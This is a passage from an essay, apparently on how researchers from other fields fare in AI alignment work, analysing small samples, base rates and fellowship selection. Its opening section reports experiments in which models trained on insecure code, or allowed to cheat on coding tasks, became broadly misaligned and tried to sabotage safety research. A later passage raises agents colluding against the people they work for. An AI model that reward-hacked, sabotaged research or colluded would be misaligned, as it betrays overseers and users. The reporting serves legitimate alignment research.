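The team then changed the training data to find the cause. The misalignment disappeared when they removed the flaws from the code. It also mostly disappeared when they kept the flaws but had the user ask for them, for instance to teach a class on computer security. Insecure code therefore caused misalignment mainly when the assistant appeared to be harming someone who trusted it.

Evans suggests that training changes the character the model plays. The text that models learn from contains few characters who secretly sabotage code but are otherwise helpful. A generally malicious character is more common and explains the same examples. He adds that this explanation is incomplete because networks can also learn narrow habits.

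The effect also appears in more realistic conditions. Researchers at Anthropic let a Claude model learn to cheat on coding tasks during reinforcement learning, and it became misaligned more broadly. When they had it work on a real codebase for safety research, it tried to sabotage the research.

Evans counts as a philosopher under the rule for assigning backgrounds, but he had also been learning ML for years. One of his two doctoral supervisors worked in ML, and he was a research assistant on an MIT project in probabilistic computing from 2013 to 2015. His thesis, *Bayesian computational models for inferring preferences* (Evans, 2015), used programs to infer what people want from their choices, even when they plan badly or hold false beliefs. The comparison between requested and unrequested flaws, which separates an act from the intention behind it, is therefore hard to credit to philosophy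 alone.

Theory predicted the fractal in Mess3, but Evans knows of no theory that predicted his result. Before announcing it, his team asked other researchers what they expected such an experiment to show, and their answers did not match what the team had found. An existing theory is one good way to decide which experiment to run, but here carefully following up a surprise also worked.

### Would exceptional ability be enough?

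Some people in the field have argued that specific skills matter less than raw ability, and that alignment should recruit the most gifted people alive. In June 2022 a user called P. posted a draft email on the forum LessWrong asking the mathematician Terence Tao to work on alignment, and invited objections before sending it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had already written that MIRI would pay Tao if he wanted to come, but every adviser had told Yudkowsky that money does not persuade people at that level to work on problems that don't interest them. A reader disagreed and cited Abhinav Kumar, who had helped solve the sphere-packing problem in 24 dimensions and then left MIT for a hedge fund.

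In *Offer the world's most intelligent/capable/qualified people a ridiculous amount of money*, Colbourn (2023) proposed a fellowship paying perhaps $5 million for a year's work. Candidates might include mathematicians who have won the Fields Medal, or anyone whom leading alignment researchers would choose for a dream team. He approached people and organisations who could have run it, but none took it on.

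Yudkowsky, quoted by Colbourn, also objected that people become recognised geniuses in fields where it is quickly clear whether a result is good. He argued that they may do less well where nobody can tell, and that funders could not judge their work either. Colbourn replied that this was a reason to run the experiment. The objection has some force for conceptual work and agent foundations, where feedback is slow, but less for interpretability, where a clever newcomer can find out within days that an idea is wrong.

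In *The Field of AI Alignment* (December 2024), John Wentworth claims instead that most alignment researchers work on what is easy, like a drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because he can see there. He imagines two newcomers. Alice spends months on eliciting latent knowledge, correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere, and leaves for policy work. Bob chooses an easier topic, produces something and gets more funding. If this happens often enough, the field fills with people like Bob, whether or not their topics matter.

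Wentworth thinks most people turn away from the hard problems because they can't see where to start, while physicists often can. He says the work requires roughly the skill of a physics postdoc, and that a doctorate in almost any other technical subject, including ML, no longer provides comparable general skill. He has only an undergraduate degree, and says the level of skill matters more than the credential. He thinks recruitment through student clubs has brought in too many people below that level, and wants physicists to form a community largely separate from the existing field.

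The selection argument is plausible, and it doesn't depend on the claim about physicists. Wentworth supports that claim mainly with his own experience, including the people he met at ILIAD, a theory conference. Simplex fits the claim well, but the rest of the table supports it less, since mathematicians, philosophers and ML researchers also found ways to work on hard problems. In a later review, one LessWrong reader wrote that Wentworth was wrong about the technical background of MATS fellows and that choosing tractable problems is often sensible. Another reviewer found the account of why people avoid hard problems insightful, but thought that researchers can also do great work by following their curiosity.

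An organiser in France replied that people had more or less tried this already, without success. He had held a symposium on corrigibility, the problem of building AI that accepts correction, and invited medallists from the International Mathematical Olympiad and students from the École normale supérieure in Paris, one of France's most selective institutions. The people who eventually did well in the field were motivated, reasoned carefully, already knew the community's ideas and were willing to publish their work online, but they were not the top students. The bootcamps he helped to run therefore selected participants on several criteria.

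The organiser also cited Scott Aaronson, a complexity theorist whose ideas had influenced logical induction and who joined OpenAI in 2022 to work on safety. Aaronson's best-known project there was a hidden statistical watermark for AI-written text, which drew on cryptography. The organiser saw this as an expert applying familiar techniques to a problem that suited them.

His experience is more direct evidence than Wentworth's speculation, but he gave no numbers. He acknowledged that his recruits were students, whereas Wentworth wanted people with years of research experience. Someone who had worked with the recruiter pointed out that they had never tried to recruit doctoral students. People who already know a community's ideas are also more likely to get its jobs, whatever the quality of their work. Christiano won a silver medal at the Olympiad in 2008, so the two kinds of people overlap.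 High ability seems to help but not to make up for a lack of interest in the problem.

### The mathematicians' debate in 2026

Jacob Tsimerman of the University of Toronto, who received the Fields Medal in July 2026, announced at a press conference that he was joining OpenAI to work on AI safety. He made the move without any special fellowship. BetaKit's *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math's highest prize* (2026) reports that he considers AI safety the most important question of our time and an ML laboratory the best place to work on it. He was interested in the subject before OpenAI hired him, having co-written a paper the year before on how AI might kill most or all of humanity. Luca Ambrogioni, a professor of machine learning, compared the appointment to "hiring Lionel Messi as project manager", though it is too early to know whether he is right.

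Other mathematicians were leaving for AI companies too, some because they feared that AI would make their research pointless. In the forum post *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom* (2026), a mathematician complains that leading colleagues were joining OpenAI without having spent five minutes thinking about catastrophic risks. The writer first wanted them to think about those risks before joining, and had a more distant hope of recruiting them to alignment.

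In the discussion that followed, one commenter thought many of the open problems were too hard or too poorly defined for mathematicians. Decision theorists, for instance, want to reason about what would follow if a false mathematical statement were true. Nothing in mathematics corresponds to this, so someone first has to do the philosophical work of deciding what properties such a situation should have. A working mathematician who sometimes thinks about these problems agreed. Another commenter asked whether the old strategy of turning alignment problems into attractive puzzles had ever produced anything useful, and nobody gave a clear example.

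Others are more hopeful. Xiaoyu He, a mathematician quoted in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026), argues that many unsolved safety problems are substantively mathematical. Levine's *Math for AI safety* (2026) lists open problems by field, so that an algebraist or a probabilist can find a suitable one. Levine divides the making of an AI system into five stages: defining what it should do, measuring that, training, testing and deployment. He writes that ML researchers often concentrate on training and testing, while the first two stages rely on mathematicians, philosophers, economists and others.

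One of his examples of a well-defined problem is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which the two players are programs that can read each other's code. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if both cooperated than if both defected. A program called FairBot cooperates if and only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two FairBots seem to be stuck, since each must prove that the other will cooperate before it cooperates itself.

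They do cooperate, because of a theorem that Martin Löb proved in 1955. If a formal system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", it can prove S. Let S be "both FairBots cooperate". The system can prove that if a proof of S exists, both programs will find it and cooperate. By Löb's theorem, it can prove S.

A real program cannot search forever, so Levine asks how long the proofs must be before two FairBots with limited search will cooperate. A mathematician could start on this without knowing any ML. It is much less clear whether the answer would help with neural networks, because ARC found it hard to prove anything useful about a network's behaviour even with 432 parameters. Levine also warns that AI agents able to read each other this well might collude against the people they work for.

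### Coding agents and the engineering barrier

All the outsiders who ran experiments needed engineering, whether their own or someone else's, and AI coding agents may now supply part of it. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, Ryan Kidd of MATS discusses why organisations have wanted Iterators most. According to the programme's summary, this is starting to change, partly because organisations are growing and partly because coding agents have begun to lower the engineering barrier to AI research.

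Working habits have changed. *How I work in ML in 2026* (2026) describes planning a change with Claude Code, letting it write the code, testing the result, and "barely writing any code myself anymore". It notes that security-sensitive parts and larger, more stable codebases may be different. The account comes from someone who already knew how to build such systems, so it is weak evidence of how a philosopher or a pure mathematician starting from nothing would fare.

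Employers still tested engineering skill. MATS favoured ML engineering over mathematics when selecting applicants for empirical research in summer 2026, although coding tests had not predicted how well its earlier fellows did.

Agents help most with writing and running code, but several of the mistakes in the seven cases were not coding mistakes. Ji and colleagues had to suspect the settings of a standard estimator, and Google DeepMind's team had to notice a difference in formatting between its prompts. An agent can check for either problem in minutes once somebody suspects it. A newcomer who has never trained a network may not know what to suspect, and no published study seems to have compared how often such newcomers make mistakes when working with an agent versus an experienced ML colleague.

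## What a small and selected sample can show

Because the seven cases lean towards successes, they can't show whether physicists, mathematicians, neuroscientists and philosophers succeed more often than ML-trained researchers. That would require a count of comparable projects that failed, which nobody seems to have made.

### Base rates

Suppose that 1,000 people entered alignment research and 50 of them, including 15 physicists, each produced one notable result. Physicists would then have produced 30% of the notable results. Whether this is impressive depends on the base rate, which is the share of all entrants who were physicists.

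| Physicists among the 1,000 entrants | Physicists who succeeded | Others who succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| 300 (30%) | 15 of 300, or 5% | 35 of 700, or 5% |
| 100 (10%) | 15 of 100, or 15% | 35 of 900, or 3.9% |

If physicists produced 30% of the results, their success rate relative to others depends on their share of entrants. If they were 30% of entrants, they succeeded as often as everyone else. If they were 10%, they succeeded almost four times as often. If they were half, they succeeded less than half as often (3% against 7%, assuming 5% of all entrants succeeded).

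Nobody seems to have published the base rate for any of the four backgrounds. The rate would also depend on who counts as an entrant. A physicist who spent three months on alignment, found nothing and went back to physics belongs in the total, but she probably left no public record of the attempt.

Team authorship makes the calculation harder. Suppose that 10% of researchers are physicists and that they join teams at random. The chance that a team of five includes at least one physicist is

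1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41

About 41% of papers by such teams would therefore involve a physicist, even if physicists contributed nothing special. The seven cases are open to the same problem, because a case qualified if anyone with one of the four backgrounds took part.

### Sample size

PIBBSS's first cohort had about four fellows from physics and related fields. If two of the four had produced notable research, their success rate would be 50%, but with so few people, a true rate anywhere from about 15% to 85% would fit the result (the 95% Wilson interval). With 20 successes among 40 fellows, the range would still be 35% to 65%.

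Comparing two groups takes many more people. Suppose one group's true success rate is p₁ and the other's is p₂. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, a study needs about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

people in each group. For rates of 20% and 30%, this gives 7.85 × 0.37 / 0.01, or about 290. MATS takes about 120 fellows per cohort, so it would need nearly five cohorts to supply two groups of that size, even if each background made up exactly half of the intake. A 10-point difference would matter a great deal to anyone deciding whom to recruit, but existing programmes could easily miss it.

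### How preselection distorts comparisons

Fellowship records can mislead too, because fellowships choose their fellows. Imagine a programme that scores applicants from 1 to 5 in mathematics and from 1 to 5 in ML. Among the applicants the two skills are unrelated, and all 25 combinations are equally common. The programme admits everyone whose scores add up to at least 8, which leaves six combinations:

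| Mathematics score | ML scores of those admitted | Average ML score |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 4 or 5 | 4.5 |
| 5 | 3, 4 or 5 | 4 |

Among those admitted, better mathematicians tend to be worse at ML, with a correlation of −0.5, because applicants with modest mathematics scores needed excellent ML scores to get in and excellent mathematicians did not.

Selection changes how useful each skill appears to be. Suppose the quality of a fellow's research equals the mathematics score plus twice the ML score. Among all applicants, each extra point in mathematics raises research quality by one point. Among those admitted, average quality is 13 whether the mathematics score is 3 (3 + 10), 4 (4 + 9) or 5 (5 + 8). An analyst who saw only the fellows would conclude that mathematics made no difference.

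Preselection may be part of the reason why MATS's coding tests did not predict how well its fellows did.

Other programmes have had similar results. Brass, Tomaiuolo and colleagues found that, in American programmes combining a medical degree with a doctorate, none of the measures from students' applications predicted how they did in the programme or how much research they did later, even when they compared the top and bottom fifths. *Yale EA's fellowship application scores were not predictive*, a post about a student fellowship, found that interview scores did not predict how engaged people later became. A commenter objected that scores can't predict much if everyone admitted scored highly. The organiser behind the post agreed that this could explain the result for two cohorts, in which about 15 people got in out of 37 or 40 interviewed. The objection was weaker for the spring cohorts, because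 the fellowship had admitted most of the applicants.

### Other differences between the groups

Even a large and complete sample could mislead if the groups differ in ways unrelated to their training. Physics departments choose doctoral students partly for mathematical ability, so a physicist's success in alignment may come from that ability rather than from anything learned in physics. Someone who gives up an established career to work on alignment may also be more motivated than an ML researcher who changes teams within a company.

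Year of entry can make a large difference. In MATS's 2025 alumni survey, 15 of the 20 respondents from cohort 7.1 had published something since the programme, compared with 6 of the 18 from the more recent cohort 8.1. Suppose that physicists and ML researchers published at the same rate within each cohort, 75% in the earlier one and 33% in the later. If 15 of 20 physicists but only 5 of 20 ML researchers had been in the earlier cohort, about 65% of the physicists and 44% of the ML researchers would have published. The physicists would appear more successful only because more of them had had longer to publish. The mix of applicants to MATS has also changed between cohorts, which MATS gives as a partial explanation for changes in later outcomes.

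The way mentors choose applicants is another difficulty. MATS's interpretability mentors favoured applicants with high mathematics scores, so a disproportionate share of mathematicians may work with those mentors and on their topics. If interpretability is easier to publish than agent foundations, the mathematicians' records will look better for that reason too. A statistician can adjust for cohort, mentor and topic if the data include them, but each adjustment needs more data, and motivation is hard to measure.

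### How well experts can judge safety research

A success rate also requires someone to decide what counts as a success. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) provide some evidence in *TASTE* of how difficult this is. They mainly wanted to test whether AI models can judge proposals for safety research, but first they had to find out how well researchers agreed with one another.

One study recruited ten safety researchers with between six months and four years of experience, and had an AI model write 135 proposals. Four researchers independently scored each proposal from 1 to 5. When one researcher preferred one proposal to another, other researchers agreed only 53% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

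The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues compared the revised preferences with those of the two researchers who had not taken part in that discussion. Agreement was 49% across all levels of confidence, so discussion did not help by itself, but it was 68% when the first researcher reported strong confidence. For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept only confident judgements in which the two scores differed by at least two points, and capped how often any one proposal could appear. They estimate that an experienced researcher matches the chosen label 77% of the time on these 92 relatively clear pairs.

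In 17% of the disagreements, one researcher had carelessly misread the proposal. More careful reading would not settle the 23% that came from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalise, or the 21% that came from different views on how to weigh importance, tractability and novelty.

The researchers in *TASTE* had only about ten minutes per proposal, as a commenter on the forum version calculated. They spent 90 minutes alone and 60 minutes in discussion on each batch of 15. Given more time, they might have agreed more often. Finished research should also be easier to judge than a proposal, since its results are known. On the other hand, the 77% applies only to pairs in which one researcher had already seen a clear difference.

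Errors in judgement make real differences harder to detect. Suppose that 20% of one group and 30% of another produce important work, and that a judge classifies each person correctly 77% of the time. (The 77% figure from *TASTE* is for pairwise comparisons, so this is only an illustration.) The judge would count about 34% of the first group as successes (0.77 × 20% + 0.23 × 80%) and about 39% of the second. The difference shrinks from 10 percentage points to about 5, so the study would need around 1,240 people per group instead of 290 to detect it.

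### What the field-wide data record

The best-known survey of the field comes from AE Studio, a software company that also does alignment research. Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024) report results from about 125 alignment researchers in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*. They recruited nearly all the respondents through an open call on LessWrong, *Survey for alignment researchers*, which promised a $40 donation to a safety organisation for each completed form.

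Berg and colleagues asked about demographics, personality, moral values and opinions on the field. More than 55% of respondents agreed that alignment should be more multidisciplinary. They were also asked whether alignment researchers need a background in computer science, mathematics, physics, engineering or something similar. But the published results include no breakdown by the respondents' disciplines. Such a breakdown would show only the mix of disciplines among people working in alignment in early 2024 who read LessWrong and chose to reply. It would leave out people who had left the field, and the survey did not measure the quality of anyone's research.

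A second dataset, from Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, covers 647 LinkedIn profiles of current participants and alumni of nine fellowship programmes, including MATS and PIBBSS. Clay found that about 80% were still working in AI safety, but he judged this quickly and by eye, and calls the result directional.

The published figures don't include discipline here either. Clay lists the connection between academic background and later career as an open question that the dataset could help answer. This seems feasible because LinkedIn profiles usually include degrees. He estimates that the profiles cover a third to a half of all alumni. He found 218 for MATS, while a commenter pointed out that the programme claimed 446. The commenter suspected that many of the missing people had left AI and no longer mentioned the fellowship. If so, the 80% is too high, and it could be more inflated for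 some backgrounds than for others.

MATS's own 2024 survey of alumni from its first four programmes shows how much missing answers can affect a result. Of the alumni it contacted, 72 (46%) replied, and 78% of those were working on alignment. The true figure would be 36% if everyone who didn't reply had left the field, and 90% if they had all stayed. MATS reported the respondents' highest degrees, but not which subjects they were in.

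### Larger studies of scientists who change field

Researchers who study science itself have much larger samples. In 2025 Ryan Hill and colleagues published an analysis in *Nature* of about 26 million papers from 1970 to 2020, along with US patents. To measure how far an author had moved, they compared the journals cited in a new paper with those the same author had cited in the previous few years:

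pivot = 1 − cosine similarity between the two lists of citations

The result is 0 if the author cites the same journals in the same proportions as before, and 1 if there is no overlap. Someone who used to cite one journal 80% of the time and another 20%, and now cites only the second, scores about 0.76.

Hill and colleagues found that 7.4% of papers with the smallest pivots were among the 5% most cited in their field and year, compared with 2.2% of papers with the largest pivots. This difference, which they called a pivot penalty, appeared in nearly every field and had grown over five decades. It also appeared when outside events, such as the COVID-19 pandemic, had pushed or drawn researchers into new subjects, so it does not arise only because weaker scientists move more.

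In The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), an outside reviewer of an earlier version of the paper praised the data but questioned the use of journals instead of fields. The reviewer also thought the timing of rewards might explain some of the penalty, and that the benefits of pivoting deserved more attention.

The study gives good reason to expect newcomers' first papers in alignment to do worse than average. It applies less well to their later careers, because a physicist who has spent five years on interpretability is no longer pivoting. Alignment is a young field, so many ML-trained researchers also had to move away from their earlier work, though usually not as far. Someone like Riechers, who applied his old theory to a new object, would probably count as having moved less far than a physicist who retrained completely. Citations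 are also an imperfect measure of whether research makes AI systems safer.

In 2010, Lars Bo Jeppesen and Karim Lakhani reported an advantage for outsiders on InnoCentive, a website where companies post scientific problems and offer prizes for solutions. Over the study period, companies posted 166 problems, and 993 people submitted solutions. Companies accepted solutions to 49 of the problems, from 59 winners.

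Jeppesen and Lakhani asked the entrants to rate how far each problem lay from their own expertise, on a scale from 1 (inside their field) to 7 (outside it). Among the 320 who gave complete answers, including 39 winners, each additional point on this scale raised the estimated chance of winning by about 3.3 percentage points. The standard error was 1.7 points, so the evidence for the effect is fairly weak. Winners reported spending an average of about 112 hours on their solutions, compared with 33 for the others, and nearly three-quarters of the winners had drawn on existing solutions.

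Selection also affects these results. Most of the companies had tried to solve their problems before posting them, some for several years, so the obvious methods from the problem's own field had often already failed. That left more room for methods from other fields. Entrants also chose which problems to attempt, so a physicist would enter only if she thought physics might help. An average of 241 people read each problem and about ten submitted an entry, so the website could benefit from outsiders even if most of them failed.

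However, Pacific Standard's *How to Win a Science Contest* reports on a later survey of 230 entrants on the same site. Oguz Ali Acar and Jan van den Ende concluded from it that outsiders should study the problem thoroughly, while insiders benefit from looking beyond their own field. The advice for outsiders fits PIBBSS's impression that most of the outsiders who succeeded with modern ML systems already knew some ML.

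InnoCentive's problems had written criteria and a company that could test the answer. ARC's estimation contest is a close equivalent in alignment. The InnoCentive result is much weaker evidence about conceptual work, where people disagree about what would count as a solution. It is also compatible with the pivot penalty, because outsiders may do worse on average but still supply some of the best answers when many of them try a problem that insiders could not solve.

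### A study that could compare backgrounds

A programme the size of MATS could produce much better evidence, because about 2,200 people applied for a single cohort in 2026. A suitable study might work as follows:

1. The organisers record every applicant's field of longest research training, along with any other fields, years of research, experience with ML and earlier publications. They do this before anyone knows the outcomes, and follow the rejected applicants as well as the fellows.
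2. They admit the strongest applicants as usual but choose among borderline cases by lottery. This shows what the fellowship itself adds, and lets some people in whose scores would normally have excluded them.
3. After two years and again after five, they collect each person's best piece of alignment research. People who produced none, or left the field, stay in the results.
4. Several experts on each topic rate the work without seeing names, employers or degrees. They record their confidence, discuss disagreements and then revise their ratings, since this combination helped in *TASTE*.
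5. The organisers publish their main comparisons in advance, so that they can't search the data afterwards for a background that happens to do well.

If 5% of one group and 10% of another produced notable work, the study would need about 430 people in each group to detect the difference. Two cohorts of applicants would include 440 physicists if one applicant in ten was a physicist, though a person who applied twice should count once. But most rejected applicants may never do alignment research, so the rates could be much lower and the study could need much larger groups.

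Blind rating would work only partly, because an expert can guess that a mathematician wrote a paper full of algebraic geometry. The study also couldn't prove that training in physics caused anyone's success, because nobody assigns people to physics doctorates at random. It would still supply the missing base rates and success rates, which are mostly what a fellowship needs to decide whom to admit.

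Five years is a long time to wait in a field where AI agents already do a growing share of the research. Giving people from different fields the same research problems would be a quicker supplement. *TasteVal* (2026) provides a model, although its purpose was to compare AI systems with people. In that study, 24 experts designed experiments for AI research tasks, with at least two experts on each task. Everyone who attempted a given task had the same time and computing budget, and the same AI coding agent wrote their code. The experts could not use AI to design experiments or interpret the results. They were also paid for 4 to 16 hours of background reading before they began.

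A similar test with a few hundred participants from physics, mathematics, neuroscience, philosophy and ML could compare research judgement while largely removing the effect of differences in programming skill. The reading period would give outsiders a chance to learn the basics. But the organisers would choose the problems, so the test could not measure whether people from some fields are better at finding problems worth working on.
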